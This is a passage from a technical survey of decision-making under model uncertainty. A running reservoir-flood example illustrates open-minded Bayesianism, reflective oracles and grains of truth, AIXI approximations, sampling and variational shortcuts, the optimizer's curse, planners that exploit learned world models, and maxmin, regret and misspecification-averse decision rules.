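If the operator's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they stay in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2 when she adds a fourth model. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that keeping this ratio doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, because the new model could have any weight.

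Suppose the operator finds that the river has almost stopped flowing into the reservoir. Each of her three models gives this a probability of 0.02, so her weights don't change, and she holds. Then she thinks that a landslide may have dammed the river upstream and that the trapped water could break through. Her new landslide model gives the low flow a probability of 0.8 and gives a flood a probability of 0.5 if she holds.

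Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the old ratios as well, but they also use the old evidence to set the new model's weight. The agent goes back to its original prior, gives the new model a share of the catch-all's weight, and applies Bayes' rule to the evidence again for all the models. Suppose the operator decides that, among the four models, the landslide model should have had a prior of 0.02. Its prior times its likelihood is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, and the total for the other three is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The landslide model's posterior weight is therefore 0.016 / 0.0356, or about 0.45, and she releases.

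The prior of 0.02 is still her own judgment, but any prior above about one in 800 would lead her to release.

Wenmackers and Romeijn call this the "vocal" phase, because the agent includes the catch-all's weight in its calculations as an unknown number. Between discoveries, they recommend a "silent" phase, in which the agent leaves the catch-all out and assumes that one of the listed models is true. They accept that all the agent's probabilities are then conditional on that assumption. The operator can say that the landslide model has a weight of 0.45 if one of the four models is true, but can't say how likely it is that one of them is true.

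*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their method can lose the usual guarantee that the agent's forecasts will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. This can happen if people keep proposing false hypotheses that fit the past too well. Suppose that after 20 tosses of a fair coin somebody proposes that those exact 20 results were certain to happen. The new hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, compared with about one in a million for the fair coin, so even a prior of 0.001 gives it a posterior weight of about 0.999. When a later toss refutes it, somebody can propose another that fits all the tosses so far.

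A "forward-looking" version preserves a form of the guarantee. It limits the priors of new hypotheses and sets each one's likelihood on past data equal to the probability the agent gave those data, so old evidence does not change a new hypothesis's weight.

| Rule | Weight on the landslide model | Average flood probability if she holds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule alone | 0 | 0.080 | hold |
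| Reverse Bayesianism alone | undetermined | 0.08 to 0.50 | undetermined |
| Open-minded, with a prior of 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.269 | release |
| Forward-looking, with a prior of 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.088 | hold |

The forward-looking operator ignores the observation that made her think of a landslide. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the model's weight from 0.02 to 0.45, but by then the water might have broken through. For one urgent decision, it seems better to count the old evidence if somebody could have written the model down without seeing that evidence. Any geologist could have described a landslide dam in advance, but nobody would have proposed that exact sequence of 20 coin tosses.

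### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that thinking of a new possibility can rightly change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although he had already considered both.

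The ratios can also change when a person only divides the old possibilities more finely. A filmgoer is wondering whether tonight's foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy when she realises that some films use harder language than others. She expects the cinema's simple-minded owner to choose a film with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so her probability for a thriller rises.

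Something similar could happen at the reservoir. Suppose the operator had taken mud high on the river banks as a sign of frequent floods, which favoured the wet model over the dry one. When she learns that landslides leave the same kind of mud, the dry model should regain some weight relative to the wet one. She had worked out how likely the mud was on a dry river without thinking of landslides, so the dry model itself has changed. If each model had already given the mud a definite probability that accounted for every possible cause, learning about landslides couldn't have changed their relative weights.

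Steele and Stefánsson accept that fixed ratios may be defensible in limited settings, such as the one Wenmackers and Romeijn study, where the new theory is incompatible with the old ones. The models people use for real decisions are rarely so well specified.

One way to save reverse Bayesianism is to split each example into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged, and then learns something, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson call this unmotivated, because the agent seems to have nothing to learn from in the second step. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) still uses a similar division, in which the agent extends its old beliefs and then conditions on whatever the discovery reveals. The old ratios all stay the same only if the second step rules nothing out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also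 allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that a theory must first explain how the agent's set of possibilities changes, and only then how its beliefs extend to the new set. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several priors and acts on the one it trusts most. A new possibility can change which prior the agent trusts most, so it may seem to break the ratio rule even though it revises every prior by that rule.

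On all these accounts, the operator has to judge what a discovery implies about her old models, because no formula for the ratios determines this.

### Agents inside the world they model

Savage's small worlds leave things out to keep a problem manageable, and an agent with more time could put some of them back. Other gaps would remain however many models the agent added. Suppose the world consists of a computer with n bits of memory and at least one bit outside it. The world then has at least twice as many possible states as the memory, so the computer can't store a different record for each state of the world.

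A short program might still generate the whole history of the world, including the computer. But a computer that ran this program step by step to predict its own next action would have to simulate itself running the simulation, and so on without end. Infra-Bayesian agents, which work with sets of partly specified models, are one attempt to do without an exact model of everything.

Two agents can cause the same trouble for each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that decides by simulating the other, neither simulation ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that a perfect predictor of programs would also lead to a contradiction, because a program could query the predictor for its own output and then output the opposite.

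### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which players can learn to predict each other. In their model, several players repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about the others. If each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies that the others actually use, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive weight a grain of truth.

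The condition is hard to meet when every player is an averaging agent. Each player needs a list of strategies the others might use. Since the others also average over such lists, each list must contain the best replies to mixtures of its own members.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example uses a list of strategies, each of which cooperates until some chosen round, or for ever, but defects permanently once the other player has defected. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best reply is also on the list. Two players who reply this way therefore end up either both cooperating for ever or both defecting for ever.

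Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can leave the best reply off the list. If the other player may be using tit-for-tat, the best reply may be to defect for a while and then return to cooperation, which no strategy on the list does. An agent that averages over a class of models is usually more complex than any model in the class. Including agents like itself therefore tends to require a larger class, and averaging over that class requires a more complex agent.

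### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

Leike and colleagues avoid this circularity with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether another program will output 1 with a probability above p. The other program may also use the oracle, and may even be the one making the query. The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, and it also has some freedom in its answers about programs that never finish.

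This freedom removes the contradiction. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the one case where a random answer is allowed.

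The new class contains every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle's help. This includes all computable strategies and the best replies to mixtures over the class. A program can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but if two actions are equally good, it might compare them forever. It therefore queries the oracle for the better action, and in a tie either answer is acceptable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that an agent that averages over such a class has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other averaging agents of equal power.

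In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper concentrated on agents that use Thompson sampling and did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof for averaging players who know the game they are repeating. In matching pennies, these players come to behave almost as though they were choosing at random, although an averaging agent never has to randomise.

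The solution has several limits:

- No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually come as close as anyone likes to the right answer, but nobody can tell when they are close enough.
- All the players must share the same oracle. If two of them used different oracles, the proof would not apply.
- Averaging players may explore too little to learn a game they don't already know, so Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling for unknown games.
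- An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as when both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect for ever.

The result shows that agents of equal power can have consistent beliefs about one another. It doesn't give an ordinary computer a way to form such beliefs, and the operators of two dams on the same river would not share an oracle.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI's class includes every computable environment, but it has another kind of gap, because its probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than one. Its hypotheses are programs, and some of them stop producing predictions. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so nobody can remove them all. For example, a hypothesis might assign a probability of 1/4 to a 0 and 1/4 to a 1, which leaves 1/2 unassigned.

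Many researchers treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it instead as complete ignorance about what comes next. The hypothesis then stands for a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. They evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over that set.

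The two readings can lead to different choices. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of 1/2 that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

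$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \times \frac{1}{2^t} \times \frac{1}{2^t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

where one factor of 1/2^t is the weight on the reward at step t and the other is the probability of still being alive to receive it. The agent prefers action 1.

Wyeth and Hutter note that action 2 is worth more than this if missing probability means ignorance. The exact value depends on which rewards are possible. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, which guarantees a total of 1. The agent also gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 1/2^t, which adds 1/3 to the value. Action 2 is therefore worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

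A third option is to drop the missing probability and rescale the rest to add up to one, which removes the danger completely. Solomonoff's method of prediction often uses this kind of rescaling.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | action 1 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | action 2 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | action 2 |

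The first two treatments both depend on seemingly minor details. Under the death reading, the choice depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we subtract 3 from every reward, always taking action 1 is worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that may kill it, because death ends the negative rewards. Under the ignorance reading, the agent prefers action 2 both before and after the subtraction, which makes action 1 worth −2 and action 2 worth −5/3. But this preference depends on the list of possible rewards. If the original list includes 0, the worst continuation gives reward 0, action 2 is again worth 2/3, and the agent chooses action 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

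They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst continuation. To average over the continuations instead, the agent would need a probability for each one, and a program that has stopped predicting doesn't provide any.

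## What goes wrong when there are too many models to compute the average?

An agent may have every model it needs, with a sensible weight on each, and still be unable to compute the average. It then has to estimate the average from fewer or simpler models, and the usual shortcuts tend to leave out improbable models in which the stakes are high. Searching through many actions adds to the error, because the search favours actions whose value the agent has overestimated.

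### The size of the sum

For a single decision, the reservoir operator needs the expected utility of each action under each model, which is six numbers. Suppose she plans 30 days ahead. Each day she holds or releases, then sees whether the river is low, normal or high. A day can go six ways, so there are 6³⁰, or about 2 × 10²³, possible histories, and each history has a probability under each of her three models. She could save work by grouping histories that lead to the same situation, but different histories usually leave her with different weights on the models.

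The class may also have too many models to sum over one by one. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, use models called prediction suffix trees, which give a probability for the next bit based on up to D of the most recent bits in the agent's history. These trees have 5 possible shapes when D is 2, 458,330 when it is 5 and more than 200 billion when it is 6. Some of the experiments set D to 96. With an infinite class, such as AIXI's, the agent can never finish the sum.

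### Sampling the models

Keeping only the most probable model takes the least work, but it led the operator to hold the water when a flood would cost 150. A better shortcut is to draw models at random according to their posterior weights and average each action's utility over the draws. The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be badly wrong.

Suppose one model with a weight of 0.001 predicts a loss of 100,000, no other model predicts any loss, and insurance costs 50. The true expected loss is 100, so the agent should buy the insurance. The probability that n samples all miss the dangerous model is 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 100 samples and 0.37 for 1,000. If they all miss it, the estimated loss is zero. If it appears once among 100 samples, the estimate is 1,000, ten times too high.

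For complicated posteriors, even drawing a fair sample is hard. A common method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the models in small random steps and may never cross from one group of plausible models to another. With neural networks, researchers often train the same kind of network several times from different random starts and treat the resulting ensemble as a sample. It usually isn't a fair one, because the networks share a design and training data and so can share their errors. Even a fair sample of five would almost certainly miss the dangerous model.

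Importance sampling draws the models from a different distribution and corrects for the change. If p is a model's posterior weight and q is the probability of drawing it, each draw counts p/q times:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(M_i)}{q(M_i)} \times \text{loss under } M_i$$

If the agent draws the dangerous model half the time, each of those draws gets a weight of 0.002. About 50 of 100 draws then contribute 200 each, so the estimate is close to 100.

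| Method | Chance that the dangerous model is absent | Standard deviation of the estimated loss | Chance that the agent buys insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable model only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 samples | 0.995 | 1,413 | 0.005 |
| 100 samples | 0.90 | 316 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 samples | 0.37 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 samples | 0.00005 | 32 | 0.93 |
| 100 samples, half of them from the dangerous model | about 10⁻³⁰ | 10 | nearly 1 |

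Importance sampling works this well only if the agent already suspects which models are dangerous. The ideal q is proportional to the posterior weight times the size of the loss, and an agent that could calculate this for every model wouldn't need to sample. A poor choice of q makes the estimate worse. If q gives the dangerous model a probability of 0.0001, 100 samples will miss it 99% of the time, and if it appears once, the estimated loss is 10,000. Partial knowledge still helps, though. For example, engineers can list the ways a dam might fail and simulate those first.

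### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, such as bell curves. Closeness is usually measured by the KL divergence D(q ‖ posterior), where q is now the approximation. The method often takes much less computation than sampling, but its errors are systematic, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal them.

Suppose the posterior has two well-separated groups of models, with a weight of 0.9 on safe rivers and 0.1 on dangerous ones. A bell curve that covers both groups has a large divergence, because it puts weight on models in between, which the posterior almost rules out. A curve that covers only the safe group has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. This is smaller, so the method drops the dangerous group. In general, leaving out a group with weight w gives a divergence of −ln(1 − w), however bad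 the consequences would be if the true model were in that group.

In 2011, Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed judging an approximation by the decision it leads to, a method they called loss-calibrated inference. Suppose releasing has a utility of 95 on any river, and holding has a utility of 100 on a safe river and 0 on a dangerous one. The safe group has a probability of 90% and the dangerous group 10%, so holding is worth 90 on average and the operator should release. She would hold if she used a curve over the safe group, but release if she used one over the dangerous group. The second curve is therefore the better approximation for this decision, even though it covers the less probable group.

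She usually can't compare approximations this way, because the comparison requires the true average. A practical version multiplies each posterior weight by an action's utility and fits the simple distribution to the result, which gives a lower bound on the action's expected utility. This can still favour the wrong action. With a single bell curve, the bound is 90 for holding but only 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 for releasing, because the curve can't also cover the 9.5 that comes from the dangerous group. A family that allowed two bell curves would avoid the error here but would need more computation.

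### A computable version of AIXI

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by restricting the class to prediction suffix trees and estimating the value of each plan by simulation. Within that class, their averaging is exact. A method called context tree weighting combines all the trees into one large tree, in which each node n stands for a string of recent bits. At every node above the maximum depth, the program stores

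$$P(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{stop}}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(n0)\,P(n1)$$

Here P_stop(n) is the probability of the bits seen after that string if the model uses no earlier bits, and n0 and n1 are the nodes that extend the string one bit further back. At the maximum depth, the value is just P_stop(n). The value at the top of the tree is the average over every model in the class, with more prior weight on smaller trees. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to D instead of 2^(2^D).

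For planning, the program builds a second tree, of possible futures, by repeating four steps:

1. From the present, follow the tree downwards, choosing actions that have done well so far or that have had few trials, and drawing each observation from the averaged model.
2. When the simulation leaves the tree, add one new node.
3. Continue with random actions until the planning horizon.
4. Include the total reward in the running average of every node on the path.

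When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, these averages converge to the values an exact calculation would give.

The agent did at least as well as two rival learning programs on every problem where Veness and colleagues compared them. In one problem, the agent had to listen for a tiger while seated, then stand up and open the door that didn't have the tiger behind it. Using 25,000 simulations and 12.6 seconds per decision, it earned an average reward of 3.97 per step. A simpler planner that tried each first action and then acted at random earned −0.97. On a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, the agent learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

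Veness and colleagues acknowledge that this class is far too limited for real images or sound. They also made the agent take occasional random actions, because planning far enough ahead to value information properly took too much computation. The search can miss a rare disaster even when the averaging is exact. If an action has a 0.001 chance of causing one immediately, the probability that none of 500 simulations of that action will show it is 0.61.

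The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the search by averaging over hypotheses about its own future reward and taking the action with the highest predicted reward, apart from occasional random actions. If the class contains the true hypothesis, the agent's expected future reward can eventually come as close as its designer likes to the best attainable. But future reward depends on how the agent will act later, so the class must include a correct hypothesis about the agent itself. Kim and Lee meet this grain-of-truth condition with an uncomputable reflective oracle.

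### The optimizer's curse

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 1.54 on average, because the agent has picked the largest of ten errors. With 100 actions the figure is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

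An error that raises or lowers all the estimates equally doesn't affect the choice. An agent that samples models should therefore evaluate every action on the same sample, so that errors common to all the actions cancel out.

This doesn't help when each action has its own rare danger. Suppose the agent has ten otherwise equal actions, and each leads to disaster under a different model with a weight of 0.001. A sample of 1,000 models has a 37% chance of missing any particular danger, but a 99% chance of missing at least one of the ten. The agent then picks an action whose danger the sample missed, because that action looks safe.

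A correct prior removes the bias. Suppose the true values of the ten actions come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates have the same errors as before. Half of the variance in the estimates then comes from the true values, so by Bayes' rule the agent should halve each estimate. The highest estimate averages 2.18, and the true value of that action averages 1.09, which matches the halved estimate. This works whichever action the agent selects, because each halved estimate is the action's expected value given all the estimates. An averaging agent with the right prior and exact calculations therefore doesn't suffer from the curse.

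If the agent instead believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 3, it multiplies each estimate by 0.9. An estimate of 2.18 becomes 1.96, but the correct figure is still 1.09. The ten actions stay in the same order, but the agent would wrongly give up a safe alternative worth 1.5. If some estimates are much noisier than others, a prior that is too wide can also change the order, because the noisiest estimates produce the most extreme winners.

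### Planners that exploit a learned model

Many robotics researchers now train a neural network to predict the results of actions, then use it to search for the action sequence with the best predicted result. These planners usually rely on one learned model instead of an average over many, so that model's errors can lead them to choose bad actions.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this exposure by running plans in a simulator after every round of the search. The main planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door to reach a position shown in a picture. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted outcomes kept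 improving. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

They traced most of this to an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it. The search therefore chose actions that were too large. The model's ordinary test error looked normal, and its predicted scores were no better than chance at identifying which of the later plans would fail.

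| Change to the planner or model on Wall | Success rate of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Three times as many sequences per round | 0.45 |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 0.52 |
| Stop after the best round | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 0.61 |
| Check the predictions against the planned actions | 0.76 |
| Further training with corrected positions | 0.82 |

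The ensemble of five models helped only partly, probably because its members had learned from the same faulty records. The more successful check uses a second small network to infer the agent's actions from the predicted results. The planner then penalises sequences whose actions don't match the inferred ones.

Wall was one of the worst cases among the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. On those six, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered success. Replanning also hid most of the damage on Wall. When each search ran for only ten rounds and the planner made a second plan after the first, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it.

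A planner can also fail because it never tries a good action. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this cause from bad scoring by giving the model a solution already known to work. In one version of a block-pushing task, the model scored the known solution above every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so better candidates would have helped. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the model never scored the known solution above the planner's candidates in the cases examined. The scoring rule itself was sound. It ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to the real outcomes, but only 54% when applied to the model's predictions. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the actions from 30 similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127. Using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

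More powerful search does not always exploit a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients with planners that sample. All of them overestimated their future reward by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon. Some overestimation was expected because of how the value estimate was trained. The researchers found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

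Retraining a model on the planner's own failures can correct the errors that caused them. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a robot arm learned inside a model that sometimes predicted a cube would attach to the arm even after the grasp had missed. The researchers ran the planner, added its attempts to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. This method requires the robot to fail first, which is acceptable with a cube in a simulator but not when the failure is a trap, meaning it can't be undone.

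### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a false model will reverse the true order of some pair of policies, unless it ranks all the policies correctly or they are all equally good under either the model or the truth. The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that include every small variation on at least one policy. It doesn't imply that a planner will choose a bad policy, or that the mistake will be large.

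The same paper limits the size of the mistake. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction of the next state and the truth, and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon, where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's formula can be rearranged to give

$$\varepsilon = \frac{h(h-1)}{h-1+1/\delta}$$

If one policy is better than another by more than ε, the model's estimate for the worse policy can't exceed its estimate for the better one by more than ε. A model that is nearly right about each step can still be badly wrong about a long plan. If δ is 0.01, the limit is 1 out of a possible total reward of 11 for a horizon of 11 steps, and about 50 out of 100 for a horizon of 100 steps.

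An agent can plan over a shorter horizon, or it can optimise less. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016), the agent starts from a default policy and pays a cost for departing from it, which represents limited computation. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$\text{default probability} \times e^{\alpha \,\times\, \text{estimated value}}$$

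At α = 0 the agent follows the default, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose ten actions have equal default probabilities, one has an estimated value of 3 and the rest have 0. With α = 1, the agent chooses the action valued at 3 about 69% of the time. Choosing other actions the rest of the time limits the damage if that estimate is wrong, but loses value if it is right.

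A second parameter in the formula sets how much the agent trusts its posterior. At one value, the agent averages over the models as usual, and at one extreme it judges each action only by the model under which that action does worst.

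## What rules can replace the average when the models are not trusted?

Under the averaging rule, a one-in-three chance has the same effect on a choice whether it comes from a fair lottery or from a guess about which model is true. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people don't follow this rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays 100 if a ball drawn from the urn is one of the bet's colours.

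| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires black to be more probable than red, because both bets in that pair pay the same on yellow. These people violate the sure-thing principle, as people do in Allais's lottery, but here they do so because they take the bet whose odds they know in each pair. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers the preferences defensible as well as common, at least when the stakes are high.

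Howard Raiffa objected that a coin toss can remove the doubt. A person who may bet on either black or yellow can let the toss decide, and then wins with probability one third whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. The reservoir operator cannot do the same, because she cannot choose which model describes her river.

### The rules at the reservoir

Before any rain, holding the water has an expected utility of −1 under the dry model, −5 under the middling one and −30 under the wet one. Releasing it has an expected utility of −10 under all three. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the models, holding averages −8, so averaging favors holding the water.

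The maxmin rule ignores the weights and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$\max_a \min_M U(a,M)$$

where U(a, M) is the expected utility of action a under model M. Holding scores −30 and releasing −10, so the operator releases. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule in 1989 from a weakened form of the sure-thing principle. It also produces Ellsberg's pattern, since red wins with probability one third at worst and black may never win.

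The operator can apply maxmin to the weights instead of the models. Suppose she thinks the wet model's weight should be between 0.1 and 0.3, and she keeps the weights of the other two models in the ratio five to three. Her credal set then contains one distribution for each wet-model weight in that range. Holding is worth −10.75 at worst, so she still releases. If the range stopped at 0.25, holding would be worth −9.4 at worst, and she would hold.

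Minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, compares each action with the best one under the same model:

$$\min_a \max_M \Big[\max_b U(b,M) - U(a,M)\Big]$$

Holding falls 20 short of releasing if the river is wet, and releasing falls 9 short of holding if it is dry. The largest regret is therefore 20 for holding and 9 for releasing, so she releases. But her choice can depend on options she doesn't take. Suppose she could also fill the reservoir to the brim to generate electricity, with utilities of 15, 0 and −60 under the three models. On a dry river, releasing would then fall 25 short of filling. The largest regret would be 25 for releasing, 20 for holding and 50 for filling, so she would switch to holding.

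Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe a rule that lies between averaging and maxmin. The agent imagines an opponent who changes the weights to make an action look bad, but pays for each change. If P is the original set of weights and Q the changed set, an action's value is

$$\min_Q \Big\{\sum_M Q(M)\,U(a,M) + t\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\} = -t \ln \sum_M P(M)\,e^{-U(a,M)/t}$$

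The new weights are proportional to P(M)e^(−U(a,M)/t), so models under which the action does badly gain weight. When t is 10, the wet model's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.79 as the operator evaluates holding. Holding is then worth −16.2, so she releases. When t is 100, the weight rises only to 0.25, holding is worth −8.65, and she holds. Her choice changes when t is about 35. The rule approaches averaging as t grows and maxmin as t approaches zero.

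Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more general rule in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. The agent averages a function of the models' expected utilities:

$$\sum_M P(M)\,\varphi\big(U(a,M)\big)$$

If φ rises more and more slowly, an action is valued less when its utility varies more across the models, even if its average utility stays the same. Penalised reweighting is the special case φ(x) = −e^(−x/t). Another choice is φ(x) = −x², which is increasing here because every utility is negative. The average of φ for holding is then −188, the same as for a certain utility of −13.7, so the operator releases.

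Maximality is a less demanding rule that permits an action unless some other action has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. If the wet model's weight may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, holding has an expected utility between −10.75 and −5.25. Neither action is better at every weight in that range, so the rule permits both and the operator has to decide in some other way.

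| Rule | Hold | Release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −8 | −10 | hold |
| Maxmin over the three models | −30 | −10 | release |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 20 | 9 | release |
| Penalised reweighting, t = 10 | −16.2 | −10 | release |
| Penalised reweighting, t = 100 | −8.65 | −10 | hold |
| Smooth ambiguity, φ(x) = −x² | −13.7 | −10 | release |
| Maximality, wet weight 0.1 to 0.3 | −10.75 to −5.25 | −10 | either |

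### Doubting the weights and doubting the models

So far the operator has doubted only her weights. She might also doubt that any of her models is right. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) gives a way to tell these doubts apart. Suppose she learned which of her models fits the river best. She would no longer need weights, but she might still doubt that the best-fitting model is right.

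An agent with this second doubt evaluates an action under model M by considering other distributions p near it, including ones that are not on the list:

$$R(a,M) = \min_p \Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[\text{utility of } a] + \lambda\,D(p\,\|\,M)\Big\}$$

A smaller λ lowers the penalty on distant distributions and so represents more doubt. With λ = 100, the most damaging distribution raises the wet model's flood probability from 0.30 to about 0.54. Holding then has an expected utility of −53.8, and adding the penalty of 12.2 gives a value of −41.6. The same calculation gives −1.7 under the dry model and −8.2 under the middling one.

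The agent still has to combine the three values. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci take the lowest, which amounts to

$$\min_p \Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[\text{utility of } a] + \lambda \min_M D(p\,\|\,M)\Big\}$$

Any distribution outside the class can count against an action, but it counts less the farther it is from the nearest model. The rule starts from an incomplete ranking like maximality's, in which one action beats another only if it does so under every model after this allowance for error. It adds an axiom of caution, under which the agent takes a sure outcome unless an uncertain action beats it in this ranking.

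Maselli shows that an agent's two doubts can vary independently. The table gives the value of holding the water for several combinations, with λ = 100 in the last column.

| How the agent combines the models | Trusts that one model is true | Doubts every model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −8 (averaging rule) | −11.6 (Lanzani's rule) |
| Average of φ(x) = −x² | −13.7 (smooth ambiguity) | −19.2 |
| Worst model | −30 (maxmin) | −41.6 (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues) |

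Maxmin gives no protection against a missing model, even though it looks like the most cautious rule. If the operator had listed only the dry and middling models, the worst value of holding would be −5, and she would hold. With the same two models and λ = 50, the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues gives holding a value of −13.9, and she releases. This criterion evaluates holding as if the flood probability were 0.28, close to the 0.30 of the wet model that she left out.

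This protection does not cover events that every listed model gives zero probability, because any distribution that allows such an event has infinite KL divergence. If none of the operator's models allows a landslide to send a wave over the dam, no value of λ will make her consider that possibility.

### Doubt that depends on the fit

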